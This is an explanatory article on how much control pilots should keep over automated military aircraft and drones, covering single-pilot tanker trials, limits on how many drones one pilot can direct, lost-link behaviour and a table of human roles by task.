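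On 25 October 2022, a KC-46 flew twice from McConnell Air Force Base in Kansas with a crew of one pilot and one boom operator. According to the 22nd Air Refueling Wing's *McConnell completes KC-46 flight with limited crew*, the crew first practised take-offs and landings, then flew a full mission in which the tanker took on and delivered fuel. The boom operator sat in the cockpit except when refuelling another aircraft. An instructor pilot was aboard throughout as a safety observer, and a second tanker with a full crew flew nearby to give advice by radio.

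These precautions were sensible for a first trial, but because of them the flights did not show what happens when the only pilot makes a mistake or falls ill. The wing published no measurements of workload or errors. Before the flights, AVweb's *Air Force Eying Single-Pilot KC-46s* reported that some KC-46 pilots were unhappy with the idea. The trial supports keeping single-pilot flight as an option for an emergency, such as getting tankers off an airfield before missiles arrive, when a less safe flight may still be better than losing the aircraft on the ground.

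Several military pilots interviewed by Scheff and colleagues said a reliable, heavily automated helicopter might need fewer people on certain missions, because "the co-pilot is bored when not flying and everything is normal". But the airline research suggests that the co-pilot is needed when the situation is not normal.

Many fighters already have only one pilot, so a second person in the cockpit can't be essential to every military flight. But a fighter pilot usually has a wingman, who can point out a wrong heading or notice that the pilot's speech is slurred from lack of oxygen. An air force that replaces the wingman with a drone loses this human check. Engineers would have to design the drone to notice such problems, which they have not yet managed to do even with a camera facing the pilot.

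### How many drones can one pilot direct?

In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can manage. Let *N* be the time a robot can work well without attention and *I* the time the person then needs to give it. A person with nothing else to do can manage about (*N* + *I*) ÷ *I* robots. If the person can spend only a share *s* of their time on them, the number falls to

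*s*(*N* + *I*) ÷ *I*

Suppose each drone can fly for 50 seconds before it needs ten seconds of a pilot's attention. A controller with no other work could manage six, since each drone needs ten seconds in every 60. A fighter pilot who can give the drones only 30 per cent of their time can manage 0.3 × 60 ÷ 10 = 1.8, which in practice means one. If the fighting intensifies and each drone needs help after only 20 seconds, the figure falls to 0.9, and the pilot can no longer manage even one. With software that let each drone work alone for 190 seconds, the same pilot could manage six.

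The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the drones need help at different times. In combat, one burst of jamming may leave them all needing help at once, just when the pilot is busiest.

Simulator research supports the idea of a limit on how many drones a pilot can manage. In 2007 Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight towards new targets. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16. The results suggested that people's performance drops once they are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. These operators sat at a desk and the missiles were highly automated, so 12 is not a realistic target for a fighter pilot. The 70 per cent limit may be more useful. If flying and fighting take up 40 per cent of a pilot's time, only about 30 per cent is left for drones before performance is likely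 to suffer.

Flight trials have used smaller numbers. In 2007 a British Tornado pilot directed three simulated uncrewed aircraft and a converted airliner standing in for a fourth. In 2025 the US Air Force announced that an F-16 pilot and an F-15E pilot each directed two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones in an air-combat exercise. These trials show that a pilot can send orders to several aircraft, but the public accounts don't show how much worse the pilots flew or fought while doing so. In 2023 Frank Kendall based the plan for 1,000 collaborative combat aircraft on two for each of 500 crewed fighters, a more cautious ratio than the desk studies might suggest.

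Hayhurst and colleagues warn that data from several drones could overload the person monitoring them, and that a tablet can show only some of it. They suggest connecting the drones to the pilot's nervous system. Even if that worked, it would help more with the limited screen space than with the demands on the pilot's attention, because the pilot would still have to think about each decision.

Approving shots would quickly use up that attention. In the cargo-plane example, checking one contact properly took 35 of the 40 seconds available. If four drones reported a target at once, the same checks would take 140 seconds. The pilot would have to let three targets go or approve some shots without checking. An air force that insists on a human decision must therefore also limit how many drones can send a pilot targets to approve.

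### When the link fails

A drone that loses contact with its pilot follows instructions written beforehand, if the software works. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link on a test flight in Maryland. It should have returned to base, but a software fault sent it into the restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control. A year earlier, an American fighter had shot down an unresponsive Reaper drone over Afghanistan before it could leave the country.

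The right instruction for a drone without a link depends on the task. The drone should keep avoiding collisions, and it can usually fly a planned route to a safe area. Holding fire is the safer default for its weapons, because the pilot's approval goes out of date. After one minute, a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour may be a kilometre away, and a bus may be where the truck was.

Hayhurst and colleagues list three conditions for human control of targeting. The person must understand how the system works, understand the situation, and be able to examine the machine's choice of target. A pilot can learn how the system works before take-off and may still know a good deal about the situation after losing contact with the drone, but cannot examine a target the drone has not yet chosen. An air force that wants drones to keep attacking without a link therefore gives up human control of those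 attacks, even if a pilot approved the mission.

If drones hold fire when they lose contact, an enemy has a reason to jam the link. Commanders could limit the effect of jamming by keeping drones close to the crewed fighter, where a short-range link is harder to jam, or by using drones that lose contact as sensors and decoys.

### The answer for each task

Machines are fairly well suited to managing sensors. They can scan faster than a pilot, and a wrong choice usually wastes only a few seconds, though the pilot should be able to point the radar elsewhere when something seems odd. Whether a machine should control a manoeuvre depends on its purpose. A human may not have time to react to a missile, while chasing an opponent is a decision about the whole formation. All the pilots whom Scheff and colleagues interviewed wanted a human in the loop for critical decisions about their own aircraft,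 including manoeuvres, although some with experience of newer automation would also accept being on the loop. These preferences are evidence of what crews will accept, but they don't show which arrangement works better.

The pilot or commander should keep the decision to call off a mission, because it involves the most information from outside the aircraft, such as news of a ceasefire, and a judgement of what the mission is worth. A drone may still break off its own attack if it loses the target or finds a civilian nearby, since someone can usually order another attack later.

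| Task | Human's place | Main reason | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | On the loop, with an override, but in practice out of it for the last seconds | There is little time, and a needless pull-up does little harm | Strong for the ground, weaker for other aircraft |
| Routine flying | On the loop | The task is well tested, and the pilot can usually correct a mistake | Strong, mostly from airliners, but pilots need manual practice |
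| Emergency diagnosis | In the loop, with a machine as a last resort if the crew can't act | Faults can be unfamiliar, and a second person catches mistakes | Moderate, from small simulator studies |
| Sensor management | On the loop | Machines scan faster, and the pilot can look again | Weak: fighters use it, but there are few published comparisons |
| Manoeuvre | On the loop within set limits, out of it when dodging a missile | Some threats leave no time, but other moves affect the whole formation | Moderate for flying ability, weak for reliability in combat |
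| Target identification | In the loop, with evidence from a second source | An enemy can deceive the software, and pilots may trust it too much | Moderate for over-reliance, weak for who identifies targets better in war |
| Weapons release | In the loop | Nobody can undo it, and policy assigns it to people | Strong for the harm of mistakes, weak for how often human approval prevents them |
| Calling off a mission | In the loop, though a drone may stop its own attack | It depends on the mission's purpose and on outside information | Weak: trials have rarely tested it |
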